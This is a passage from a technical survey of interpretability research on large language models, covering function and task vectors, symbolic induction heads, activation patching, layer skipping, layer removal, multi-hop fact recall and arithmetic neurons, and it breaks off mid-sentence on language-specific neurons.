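Todd and colleagues tested five models, three of them versions of Llama 2. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to about 70 billion parameters. They used 11 tasks: antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation between English and four other languages.

They also tested task vectors, which Hendel, Geva and Globerson proposed in 2023. A task vector is the whole residual stream at the last token of a prompt with examples, taken at one layer. Both methods fit one formula:

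z_new = α · z + λ · v

For a function vector, α is 1, so the method adds v to the existing activation. For a task vector, α is 0 and λ is 1, so v replaces the activation. Extracting a task vector doesn't require searching for attention heads, but the vector also includes all the other information at that position.

Da Silva and colleagues measured the vector's success against the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table shows the share of model-task combinations in which the vector, at the best layer, recovered at least a given fraction of that accuracy.

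| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The search for the best settings covered 2 to 1,024 heads and values of λ from 0.5 to 64. The figures are optimistic because the settings for each combination were chosen by how well they did on only 50 test words.

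The results are closer to those of Todd and colleagues than they seem. In GPT-J, the original function vectors scored between 19.7% on past tenses and 83.2% on capitals, so none of the six main tasks would have reached 90%. Even the average for Llama 2 70B, 83.8%, is below that threshold, and many individual tasks can fail despite a high average.

Model size predicts how well task vectors work, but not how well function vectors do. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more, four of which have 70 or 72 billion. Function vectors showed almost no pattern, except that they usually did badly at translation out of English. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct is one of the study's examples of a model in which they were unreliable. Todd and colleagues found the strongest effects in their largest models, but they compared sizes only within Llama 2, and differences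 between model families can easily outweigh such a trend. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that in Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, function vectors failed to set a task when the prompt contained no examples.

Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' number of layers and heads, vocabulary size and other features, and found none. Instruction tuning made function vectors work better on average and task vectors worse.

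They also questioned whether a few heads are enough to represent the task. In Mistral 7B, the function vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Translation out of English worked best with 64 or more heads across the models. A vector that needs half the heads may still make the model perform the task, but researchers can't use it to locate where the model represents that task.

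### Rules over random tokens

Giving antonyms and naming capitals draw on what a model learned about words in training. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which that knowledge doesn't help. Yang and colleagues called their main model Llama3-70B in the first version, released in February 2025, and specified Llama 3.1 70B in the extended version of June 2025. This model has as many layers and heads as Llama 2 70B.

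Each prompt contains two complete examples and an unfinished third. In every line, the third token repeats either the first (the rule ABA) or the second (ABB). Here is a prompt for ABA:

- iac, ilege, iac
- ptest, yi, ptest
- ks, ixe, …

The right answer is "ks", whereas under an ABB rule it would be "ixe". The tokens are random and no token appears in more than one line, so the model can find the answer only from the pattern of repetition. Psychologists have used such patterns to study rule learning in infants. Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly 95% of the time.

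Yang and colleagues propose that it does so in three stages, each with its own kind of attention head:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the last token of each example with the tokens before it. At the second "iac", they attend to the first one. They copy its place in the line instead of its identity, which marks the token as an instance of the variable A.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt read these marks from the examples. They predict that the next item is also an A.
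3. In later layers, retrieval heads use A as a pointer to the first token of the unfinished line, and copy "ks".

The last stage closely resembles the answer lookback in the belief stories, where an ordering ID leads the model to a word.

### Swapping the rule but not the answer

To find the first two kinds of head, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts with different rules and the same answer.

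| | First example | Second example | Unfinished line | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination prompt (ABA) | iac, ilege, iac | ptest, yi, ptest | ks, ixe | ks |
| Source prompt (ABB) | ilege, iac, iac | yi, ptest, ptest | ixe, ks | ks |

A head that carries the word "ks" carries it in both runs, so patching it should change nothing. Patching a head that carries the variable will change A to B, which corresponds to "ixe" in the destination prompt. The predicted answer, "ixe", is wrong for both prompts, as "beer" was in the belief experiments.

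The causal mediation score measures how far a patch moves the model towards the predicted answer:

s = [logit(ixe) − logit(ks)] in the patched run − [logit(ixe) − logit(ks)] in the destination run

A positive score shows that the patch shifted the model's output in the predicted direction, but not necessarily by enough to change its answer. For example, if "ks" leads by 6 before the patch and by 5 after it (invented numbers), the score is −5 − (−6) = 1, but the model still answers "ks".

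To find symbol abstraction heads, the researchers patched the last tokens of the two examples. To find symbolic induction heads, they patched the last token of the prompt. For retrieval heads, they used a different pair of prompts, in which the source prompt kept the rule ABA but had "ixe, ks" as its unfinished line, so its answer was "ixe". This third test is weaker because any head that carries the finished answer would pass it, whether or not it had used a variable as a pointer.

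With 5,120 heads to test, some will score above zero by chance. The researchers estimated how high the best head in the model might score by chance by randomly swapping the patched and unpatched values 5,000 times. They kept only heads above a threshold that would be reached by chance less than 5% of the time. Relatively few heads passed, and the three kinds appeared across the layers in the predicted order. The best single heads scored only about 0.5 for symbol abstraction and around 1 for the other two kinds, so the model probably needs several of each.

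The patches cannot distinguish a variable from an item's position. Under these two rules, A always refers to the first item and B to the second, so a head that writes "second item" would produce the same result as one that writes "B". The difference may be mostly one of wording, since the proposed mechanism builds the variable from the position of the matching token. But it matters for Yang and colleagues' broader conclusion that language models reason by processing symbols, because an ordering ID is much simpler than a symbol in a general-purpose program.

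### Where the heads attend and what they need

The attention patterns largely agreed with the proposal. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item of an example to the first under ABA, and to the second under ABB. This pattern was sharper in the second example. Symbolic induction heads attended from the end of the prompt to the last item of each example. Retrieval heads attended to the token that the model was about to repeat.

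The heads' outputs match the account less closely. The outputs of the first two kinds of head were most similar between prompts with the same variable, but they also kept some information about the tokens themselves. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ABA from ABB in these outputs. Its accuracy was above 98% on tokens that were not in its training data, so some part of each output represents the rule independently of the tokens. This result does not show that later layers use only that part. The researchers leave open whether the model carries out a symbolic procedure exactly or only approximates one.

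To test whether the model needs these heads, the researchers removed them one after another, starting with the highest-scoring. The probability of the correct answer fell quickly to zero for each of the three kinds. When they removed random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all heads in the model to get the same effect. These controls rule out general damage to those layers as the cause of the drop. The heads may also serve other tasks, since removing heads that the model needs for all in-context learning would cause the same drop.

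### The link to function vectors

An ordinary induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Across the heads of Llama 3.1 70B, the score for symbolic induction had a correlation of only 0.11 with the score for ordinary induction, but 0.86 with the average indirect effect (AIE) that defines function vectors. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same set, and that a function vector can be the output of a search for a pattern among variables.

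This holds more clearly for the ABA and ABB rules than for function vectors in general. Yang and colleagues measured the AIE on ABA and ABB prompts, so both scores come from patching the same heads on the same task, whereas Todd and colleagues averaged it over tasks such as antonyms and translation. Yang and colleagues also found the same three stages, in the same order, in letter-string and verbal analogies. Heads that mattered for the ABA and ABB rules tended to matter for letter strings too. For verbal analogies, the correlations in head importance were low or even negative, both with the other tasks and between antonyms and synonyms, so many of the heads used for the ABA and ABB rules are not used there.

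Later interventions support the link within the rule task. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* followed the three stages in three model families as the number of examples grew. Adding a strengthened function vector to a prompt without examples raised accuracy to as much as 86% and largely replaced the induction stage. The circuit also works before the model can use it reliably. With one example, accuracy was 17%, but patching in activations from a prompt with more examples raised it to 88%. The contribution of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten, so the extra examples seem to strengthen a mechanism that is already active.

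### The same stages in smaller models

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching on 12 other models, with ten examples in each prompt.

| Family | Sizes | Accuracy on the rule task | All three kinds of head |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million to 1.5 billion | low | no robust symbol abstraction heads |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9 and 27 billion | nearly perfect | yes |
| Qwen2.5 | 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion | nearly perfect | yes |
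| Llama 3.1 | 8 and 70 billion | nearly perfect | yes |

The researchers suggest that the mechanism may emerge only above a certain size of model or training set. The number of parameters is unlikely to be the main factor. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, lacks the mechanism, while the smallest Gemma 2, with about 2 billion, has it. The two models differ far more in age and training than in size. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that size is essential. It reports three heads in the first layer of a model trained for the study that resemble symbol abstraction heads in their attention patterns, outputs and behavior when patched.

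Unusually, most of the evidence comes from the large model, Llama 3.1 70B. Researchers examined attention patterns, compared outputs and removed heads only in that model, and tested the other 12 models only by patching. They therefore know that models from 2 to 72 billion parameters contain heads with the expected effects, but they have shown mainly at 70 billion that the model depends on those heads.

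### Patching one position or many

Adding a function vector at one position changes the task a model performs. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) found no such change when they patched activations at a single position in Llama 3.2 3B. They used eight tasks, such as writing a word in capitals, repeating it, or giving its length. They took activations from prompts with five examples of one task, patched them into prompts with five examples of another, and counted how often the model switched to the task the activations came from. The table shows the results for patching from "capitals" into "repeat".

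| Positions patched | Layers | Model switches to the source task |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the last example | all 28, one at a time | 0% |
| First token of the new word | all 28, one at a time | 0% |
| All example inputs | 8 | 0% |
| All example outputs | 8 | 94% |
| All tokens of all examples | 8 | 96% |

A classifier could identify the task from the activation of the last token in the last example with 100% accuracy. Yet for all the pairs of tasks, replacing that activation had no effect and setting it to zero did no harm, because the model could still infer the original task from the other examples.

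This does not contradict the work on function vectors, which differs in two ways. Todd and colleagues added their vectors at the last token of the prompt, where the model has already gathered information from the examples, and Cheng and Zhang did not test that position. Todd and colleagues also used prompts with no examples or with shuffled ones, so there were no consistent examples to counteract the vector. In Llama 3.1 70B, patches at single positions inside the examples did move the logits in the predicted direction, but a small shift counts as 0% if the answer stays the same.

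Even patching many positions usually failed. Over all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, the model switched tasks in 16.7% of cases on average, and for 40 pairs the rate was below 10%. Activations from "write in capitals" did not transfer to a version of the same task that added a full stop. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the examples carry a template for the form of the output, not an abstract task. Opiełka and colleagues' result on prompt formats is consistent with this. The ABA and ABB experiments don't show which of the two large models use, because every answer is a single token and the format never changes.

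Cheng and Zhang repeated the experiment in three other models, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The best pair of tasks transferred in 40 to 90% of cases, again at about 30% of the model's depth. In an 80-layer model, that would be around layer 24, close to the layer where Todd and colleagues added function vectors to Llama 2 70B. A test at that size is computationally feasible, since patching all example outputs together takes one pass per layer, or 80 passes for a pair of prompts.

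## Skipping layers and answering two-step questions

Several of the mechanisms described so far work in stages, with later layers using what earlier ones produced. In the belief stories, for example, Llama 3 70B computes a drink's place in the story before it retrieves the word. A model with more layers could in principle complete more such steps before it outputs a token, or it could spread the same few steps over more layers.

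Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, investigated which of these happens, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which they ran on a remote server. Across 132 open base models, those with more layers tended to score higher on benchmarks, even after the researchers controlled for width. But their interventions suggest that the second half of the layers mostly adjusts the next-token prediction and rarely produces results that later computation uses.

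### Skipping one layer

To skip a layer, researchers leave its output out of the residual stream. The experiment has three steps:

1. Run a prompt and save the residual stream h(l) that enters each layer l.
2. Run the same prompt again but skip layer s, so that layer s + 1 receives exactly what layer s received. Save the new streams, h̄(l).
3. For every later layer l, compare what it adds to the stream in the two runs.

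If c(l) = h(l+1) − h(l) is the contribution of layer l in the first run and c̄(l) is its contribution in the second, the relative change is

change(s, l) = ‖c(l) − c̄(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Suppose that layer 50 normally adds the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, but adds (3, 1) when the researcher skips layer 10. The difference has length 3, so the relative change is 0.6. (These numbers are invented.) A value near zero means that layer 50 does the same work with or without layer 10.

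Csordás and colleagues used ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. For each pair of layers, they kept the largest value over all tokens and problems, because a late layer might matter only in the rare cases where a problem needs deep computation.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later layers' contributions a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Yet the second-half layers mattered just as much for the model's output probabilities. The researchers concluded that these layers do important work on the prediction largely independently of one another.

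Other measurements change at about the same depth. Around the middle of the model, the layers' outputs become much smaller relative to the residual stream, and they grow again only in the last few layers. Many layers before the middle partly cancel what the stream already contains, while later layers mostly reinforce it. The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the stream after an earlier layer, as if the model ended there. The lens's five highest-ranked tokens begin to match the model's final top five around the middle.

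### Current and future tokens

A second version of the experiment separates a layer's effect on the current token from its effect on later ones. The researchers chose a position, skipped the layer only up to that position, and measured changes only after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top.

Part of this result follows from the architecture. A layer can influence later positions only through the attention heads of the layers above it, and layer 70 has only ten of those. The experiment also uses the same text in both runs, so it does not measure any effect layer 70 has on later text by helping to choose the next word. The answer may therefore still depend on a layer that has no measured effect on future tokens.

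The measured effect drops around the middle of the model, even though about 40 layers remain to pass information on. If it depended only on the architecture, it would decline gradually towards the top. The drop is therefore good evidence that computation at later tokens mostly uses results from the first half of the model.

### The depth score

Csordás and colleagues then asked whether harder problems make use of later layers, which *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) calls adaptive depth use. They summarized each set of problems in a single number, the depth score:

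d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

Here e(l) is the average effect that skipping layer l has on all later layers at future positions. The score is the average layer number, weighted by e(l). In a model with four layers, the score is 20/10 = 2 if the effects are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and 30/10 = 3 if they are 1, 2, 3 and 4.

They computed the score for MATH, a set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, and for MQuAKE, whose questions require a chain of up to four facts. They used 20 random examples for each difficulty level in MATH and each number of facts in MQuAKE. The score stayed flat on both datasets.

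A test on single prompts gave a similar result. The researchers replaced the residual stream at one token with an average, layer by layer, to find how deep into the model that token's information was needed. In an arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of the model. If the model had worked through the steps in order, the numbers for later steps should have mattered in later layers too, but they did not. The pattern was less clear for a question that combined two facts.

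The researchers concluded that the model uses the same depth of processing for every problem and does not build solutions out of intermediate results. They acknowledged that this does not explain how the model solves difficult problems.

### Problems with the method

Taking the maximum over ten problems makes the small effects more convincing than the large ones. If the largest value is close to zero, no token in the sample depended much on the skipped layer, but a large value may come from a single unusual token. The maximum was used to catch computations that the model rarely needs, though ten problems can still miss them.

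Like zero ablation, skipping a layer can put the model in unusual states. This is a particular concern for the earliest layers, because every later layer receives the disturbance. The large effects of skipping early layers therefore don't necessarily mean that later layers build on their results. In the second half of the model, a small effect can understate a layer's role if neighbouring layers do similar work, since skipping one leaves the others in place.

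The depth score has further weaknesses. MATH includes step-by-step solutions, and a harder problem may need more steps rather than more layers for each token. MQuAKE is a better test in this respect, but the researchers chose its questions at random, whether or not the model could answer them. A model that fails a four-fact question may not have carried out any of the extra steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the much smaller Llama 3 8B on the same dataset. When the model could recall each of the facts a question required, it correctly answered 59% of two-fact questions and 41% of four-fact questions.

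The interventions can detect deeper computation when it occurs. Csordás and colleagues also trained 244-million-parameter models on arithmetic alone, and these models did use more layers for later steps. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of problem had little effect beyond the last one or two tokens before the answer.

### Other sizes and families

The appendix repeats the skipping experiment on models from 8 to 405 billion parameters.

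| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same as 70B |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Same as 70B |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | All layers matter somewhat more for future tokens, but the two halves still differ sharply |
| Qwen 3 8B and 14B | Same pattern, but weaker |
| Qwen 3 32B | Late layers again matter less for future tokens, but early layers barely build on each other across positions until about layer 40 |

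Qwen 3 32B also differs from Llama in that its layers' contributions do not shrink in the second half of the model. The depth score was flat in every model for which the researchers report it. These models include all three Qwen models but not Llama 3.1 405B.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that the share of layers a model effectively uses stays roughly constant as models grow and does not rise with task difficulty. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning reason better, but they do not use a larger share of their layers.

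If large models only spread the same computation over more layers, the layers of a small model should match those at the same relative depth in a large one. Csordás and colleagues tested this by training linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were at the same relative depth. This is weaker evidence than the interventions, because it covers one pair of models and because different computations can produce similar representations.

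Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied the same measure of relative change to models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, again with ten GSM8K problems. They found that skipping middle layers had the largest effects, even when they skipped a layer only while the model processed the question and let it generate the answer normally.

### Removing half the layers of Llama 2 70B

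Before these experiments, researchers had already found that they could delete many layers permanently. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for blocks of n layers that barely change the residual stream. They compared the stream x(l) that enters the block with the stream x(l+n) that leaves it, at the last token:

distance = (1/π) · arccos[ x(l) · x(l+n) / (‖x(l)‖ ‖x(l+n)‖) ]

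This distance is the angle between the two vectors, scaled so that opposite directions have a distance of 1. When the angle is small, removing the block should barely change the input to the layers after it. The researchers removed the block with the smallest distance, then repaired some of the damage by briefly training the model on web text, a step they call healing.

| Test of Llama 2 70B | Effect of removing layers |
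|---|---|
| MMLU | Stable until 40–50% of the layers are gone, then a sudden drop to chance |
| MMLU with written reasoning | Also stable at first |
| GSM8K | Worse as soon as any layers are gone |
| HellaSwag | Worse as soon as any layers are gone |
| Predicting web text, after healing | Slowly and steadily worse |

Up to 32 of the 80 layers therefore seem unnecessary for choosing answers on MMLU. This experiment removes neighbouring layers together, which also rules out the possibility that each layer seems unnecessary only because the next one can replace it.

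The contrast with GSM8K suggests that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge. But GSM8K also requires the model to write a long solution, in which small errors might add up. Gromov and colleagues tested this by having the model write out its reasoning on MMLU. Its score again held up over a range of layer removals, which counts against the explanation based on length. The control is imperfect because, before any layers were removed, accuracy was only about 43% with written reasoning, compared with about 69% without it. Removing layers also hurts performance on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, so the damage is not limited to mathematics.

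The position of the removed block also matters. Without healing, removing the deepest layers except the final one made accuracy fall quickly towards chance. After healing, this simple method worked about as well as choosing the block by angle. The first result fits the finding that late layers are important for the current prediction. The second is weaker evidence about the original model, because healing changes its parameters.

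### Models that gain layers during training

Transformers may underuse the second half of their layers because of ordinary training, in which case the problem could be avoided. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained models that start small and repeatedly gain four layers in the middle, copied from existing ones. They used two versions, MIDAS and LIDAS, which copy slightly different layers. For comparison, they trained an ordinary model and one with LN-Scaling, a change to the normalization meant to make deep layers more useful. The table shows results for the larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers.

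| Training method | Depth score | Maths word problems | Synthetic reasoning tasks | Factual questions (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | reference | 13.8% | 34.8% | 18.6 |
| MIDAS | higher | 16.1% | 40.9% | 18.5 |
| LIDAS | higher | 18.6% | 47.3% | 19.1 |
| LN-Scaling | lower | 11.0% | 44.4% | 18.6 |

On one of the synthetic tasks, the ordinary model nearly reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving until the last layer. Skipping late layers also harmed the grown models more. The depth score can therefore detect a difference in how models use their layers, which makes the flat score in Llama 3.1 70B more informative.

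However, a higher depth score does not reliably mean better reasoning. The model with LN-Scaling had a lower score than the ordinary model but did better on the synthetic tasks. It is unknown whether growing a model of 70 billion parameters in this way would have the same benefits.

### Recalling two facts in a row

MQuAKE questions require a model to recall facts that the prompt does not state. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", for example, it can recall that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then name his mother. Researchers call Stevie Wonder the bridge entity and each act of recall a hop. A model that answers without writing any reasoning must do both hops internally or find the answer by a shortcut.

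In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues examined the two steps separately in Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their 45,595 prompts combined facts in 52 ways, such as "mother of song's singer".

For the first hop, the researchers applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at the end of the song's title and recorded the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then replaced the song with "Thriller", or "the singer" with "a plagiarist". If the model recalls Stevie Wonder as the bridge entity, the original prompt should give the higher log probability.

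For the second hop, they intervened on the same activation, x. If R(x) is the recall score just described, they pushed x in the direction that raises it fastest:

x_new = x + α · ∇R(x)

They then checked whether a very small push made the model's output more similar to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", as it should if later layers use the bridge entity to find the answer. Random guessing would succeed half the time in both tests.

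| Best layer in each model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, different song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, different relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |
| Types of prompt above 80% on the first hop (different song) | 18 of 52 | 25 of 52 | 34 of 52 |
| Types of prompt above 80% on the second hop | 10 of 52 | 7 of 52 | 5 of 52 |

The larger model recalled the bridge entity more often, but there was no evidence that it used the entity more often. These are averages, and results varied widely between types of prompt. For prompts that ask for the president of the country with a given anthem, the second hop succeeded in 82% of cases in the 70-billion-parameter model.

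These percentages are the share of prompts for which the score moves in the right direction, however slightly, so they are not accuracies. The second test also changes the activation only in the direction that makes the name "Stevie" more likely at the output. If the 70-billion-parameter model passes the bridge entity to later layers in some other form, the test would miss it, so the flat result for the second hop could reflect a limit of the measurement.

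When the researchers changed the song, both hops succeeded in 46% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 25% for random guessing. The joint figure adds little evidence of a connected two-step process beyond the separate success rates of 71% and 64%, because two unrelated tests with those rates would both succeed 45% of the time.

### Sending a late activation back

Yang and colleagues' recall score depends on a single token of the name. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) read activations with a more flexible method, Patchscopes. They copied an activation from a question such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" into a placeholder in another prompt. That prompt contained short descriptions of a country, an actor and a company, so that the model would continue by describing whatever the activation represented. They counted a success if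 any of three continuations named the right entity.

They first removed questions that a model could answer without the starting entity (such as "Imagine") or without the relation. Among the remaining questions that Llama 3 70B answered correctly, Patchscopes found the intermediate answer (such as John Lennon) at the last token of the starting entity in 63% of cases, and the final answer (such as Yoko Ono) at the last token of the prompt in 86%.

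The researchers also studied questions on which the model knew both facts separately but failed to combine them. They suspected that the first hop finishes too late, after the layers that store the second fact. To test this, they used a method called back-patching. They saved an activation from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the activation at the same token in an earlier layer, so that it passed through some of the layers a second time. With the best pair of layers for each question, back-patching corrected 57.3% of the 595 failures in Llama 3 70B when applied at the end of "Imagine", and 57.8% when applied at the last token.

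| Model | Layers | Bridge entity first found | Answer first found | Gap as a share of all layers | Failures corrected (end of "Imagine" / last token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 22.8% | 41% / 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 23.0% | 32% / 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 14.4% | 39% / 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 4.5% | 57% / 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 27.2% | 66% / 56% |
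| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 23.6% | 63% / 62% |

The third and fourth columns give the average layer at which Patchscopes first found each entity, in questions the model answered correctly.

The success rates for back-patching are upper bounds. A question counts as corrected if any pair of layers produces the right answer, and only someone who already knows the answer can pick that pair. A model with 80 layers has 3,160 possible pairs, while one with 32 layers has 496, so the method gets more attempts on larger models. Some of these attempts might succeed only because they disturb the model's original answer. Testing the same number of random changes to the activation would give a useful baseline.

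Evidence that the two hops happen in order is also weakest in the largest model. In Llama 3 70B, the answer appears on average only 3.6 layers after the bridge entity. At the last token, the bridge entity first appears at layer 35.2 on average, later than the answer. These averages don't prove that the order is reversed, because Patchscopes does not always find both entities and the averages therefore cover different sets of questions. But they are consistent with the two hops overlapping.

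The evidence is mixed on whether models fail two-step questions because they complete the first step too late. In Llama 3 70B, the bridge entity (the answer to the first step) appeared about two layers later in failures than in successes, and in Llama 3 8B it appeared three layers later. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in failures.

### Later work on the order of the hops

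Later studies offer competing explanations, though mostly from models with far fewer than 70 billion parameters. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the closest to Biran and colleagues' account, attributes failures of the second hop on unfamiliar cases to a mismatch between the layers that represent a fact and those that reason with it. *Back Attention* (2025) instead attributes failures to competition between the two entities. In Llama 2 7B, late layers at the first relation (such as "performer") had a stronger influence on failed questions about people. These layers made the model more likely to output the bridge entity and less likely to output the answer.

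Liu and colleagues question whether models take the steps in order. Using Patchscopes on Llama 3 8B, they found that on questions with four facts, the final answer appeared at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity appeared at the subject, at layer 5.6. They found no reversal on questions with two facts. Activations from early layers produce noisy descriptions, but the reversal on four-fact questions remained after they filtered these out. They propose that early layers recall many facts related to the question and that attention in later layers selects among them.

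Larger systems have been tested only behaviourally, without interventions. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of undisclosed size, on questions chosen to exclude shortcuts. Overall, GPT-4o combined the facts successfully in only 7.6% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 8.4%. The rates were 84.5% and 82.6% when the bridge entity was a country, but 5.7% and 6.7% when it was a year. The high rates for countries are consistent with the strong results for anthems in Llama 2. Larger models in each family answered only slightly more questions correctly.

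### Two hops within a fixed depth

Two-step recall may be compatible with the flat depth score, even though it requires a model to build one result on another. In Llama 3 70B, both the bridge entity and the answer appear before layer 40 on average, so the model could carry out two hops in order without using the second half of its layers for either. Biran and colleagues found that the MLPs first favoured the output word at layer 68 on average, long after Patchscopes could find the answer. This fits the view that late layers mainly refine the prediction.

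The belief experiments are harder to reconcile with the view that late layers do not build on earlier ones. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses a pointer from earlier layers to turn a drink's place into a word, so at least one computation in the second half builds on an earlier result. The depth score would hardly register this step because it counts only effects on future tokens. The view is therefore well supported for the information that later tokens receive, but too broad for the current token.

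The back-patching results and the flat depth score also support each other to some extent. If late layers could recall the same facts as early ones, the model could complete the second hop whenever the bridge entity became available, and back-patching would help little. If a model could recall facts only within a fixed range of layers, it would fail on some two-step questions, and its depth score would not rise on harder ones.

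The lack of improvement in the second hop from 7 to 70 billion parameters is consistent with this, although it comes from a different measure with its own limitation. Together, these results suggest that scaling Llama from 7 or 8 to 70 billion parameters improved its recall of single facts more than its ability to combine them without written reasoning. They don't establish a limit for large models in general. Qwen 3 32B distributes its computation differently from Llama, and the models that gained layers during training show that the same architecture can make more use of its depth.

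## Removing single neurons, activations and experts

Llama 2 70B can lose up to 40% of its layers with little effect on its MMLU score, but removing much smaller parts can do far more harm. Researchers have switched off chosen neurons, single numbers in the residual stream, and a few of the thousands of small networks, called experts, in a mixture-of-experts model. Some removals took away a particular ability, such as writing in French, while others left the model unable to produce coherent text and lowered its scores on every test.

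### Arithmetic neurons

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic with a general procedure, such as column addition, or from memory. They worked mainly on Llama 3 8B. They tested Llama 3 70B briefly and reported most of that test in an appendix.

The prompts were sums such as "226 − 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300. The model outputs the whole answer, 158, as one token. To find the neurons involved, the researchers patched one neuron at a time with its activation from another sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured

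effect = ½ · [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

Here r is the right answer (158), r′ is the answer to the other sum (38), and P and P\* are probabilities before and after the patch. Because the changes are relative, doubling a tiny probability of 38 counts as much as halving the probability of 158. The researchers found that the most important parts were much the same when they used logits instead of probabilities.

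In the 8-billion-parameter model, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5%, were enough to answer correctly when the other neurons in those layers were set to their averages. The researchers then checked whether each important neuron follows a simple rule:

1. They recorded the neuron's activation at the equals sign for every pair of numbers.
2. If the rule was supposed to promote the answer directly, they multiplied each activation by the amount the neuron's output vector adds to the logit of the right answer.
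3. They listed the k sums that fit the rule, and the k sums with the highest values for the neuron.
4. If the two lists overlapped by at least 60%, they assigned the neuron to that rule.

| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The second number leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digits | The result has a 6 in the tens place |
| Equal numbers | Both numbers are the same |
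| Several results | The result of a division is 4, 5 or 7 |

In Llama 3 8B, 91% of the important neurons fitted at least one rule. Since the researchers tried many ranges, remainders and digit patterns, some matches may be loose. The ablations are better evidence that the rules matter. When the researchers set all the neurons for one rule to zero, accuracy on sums that fit the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other sums fell by less. Each sum fits several rules, so the remaining neurons could often still produce the answer.

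The researchers therefore also removed neurons from all the rules that fit a given sum, and compared this with removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit it. Accuracy fell much further when the removed neurons' rules fit the sum, in both the 8B and the 70B model. The comparison is strong because both sets of neurons take part in arithmetic, but it does not show whether the same neurons also have other functions in ordinary text.

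| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers where a probe can read the answer | 16–32 | 39–80 |
| Accuracy on addition | 97% | 97% |
| Accuracy on subtraction | 96% | 99% |
| Accuracy on multiplication | 84% | 99% |
| Accuracy on division | 92% | 73% |

Both models start to write the answer about halfway through their layers. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models combine many memorized rules instead of following an algorithm. The larger model scores 99% on multiplication, so such a mixture can be very accurate. Its low score on division may be partly due to the format, since the expected answer drops the remainder and the prompt does not include that instruction. The researchers' conclusion applies only to models that treat a number such as 158 as one token, and a model that writes one digit at a time could use a different method.

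### Language-specific neurons

Llama 2 70B was a main test model for Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*. They ran it on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages and recorded p(k), the share of tokens in language k on which a neuron's activation was above zero. Dividing each p(k) by the sum over all seven languages gives q(k), and the selection score is

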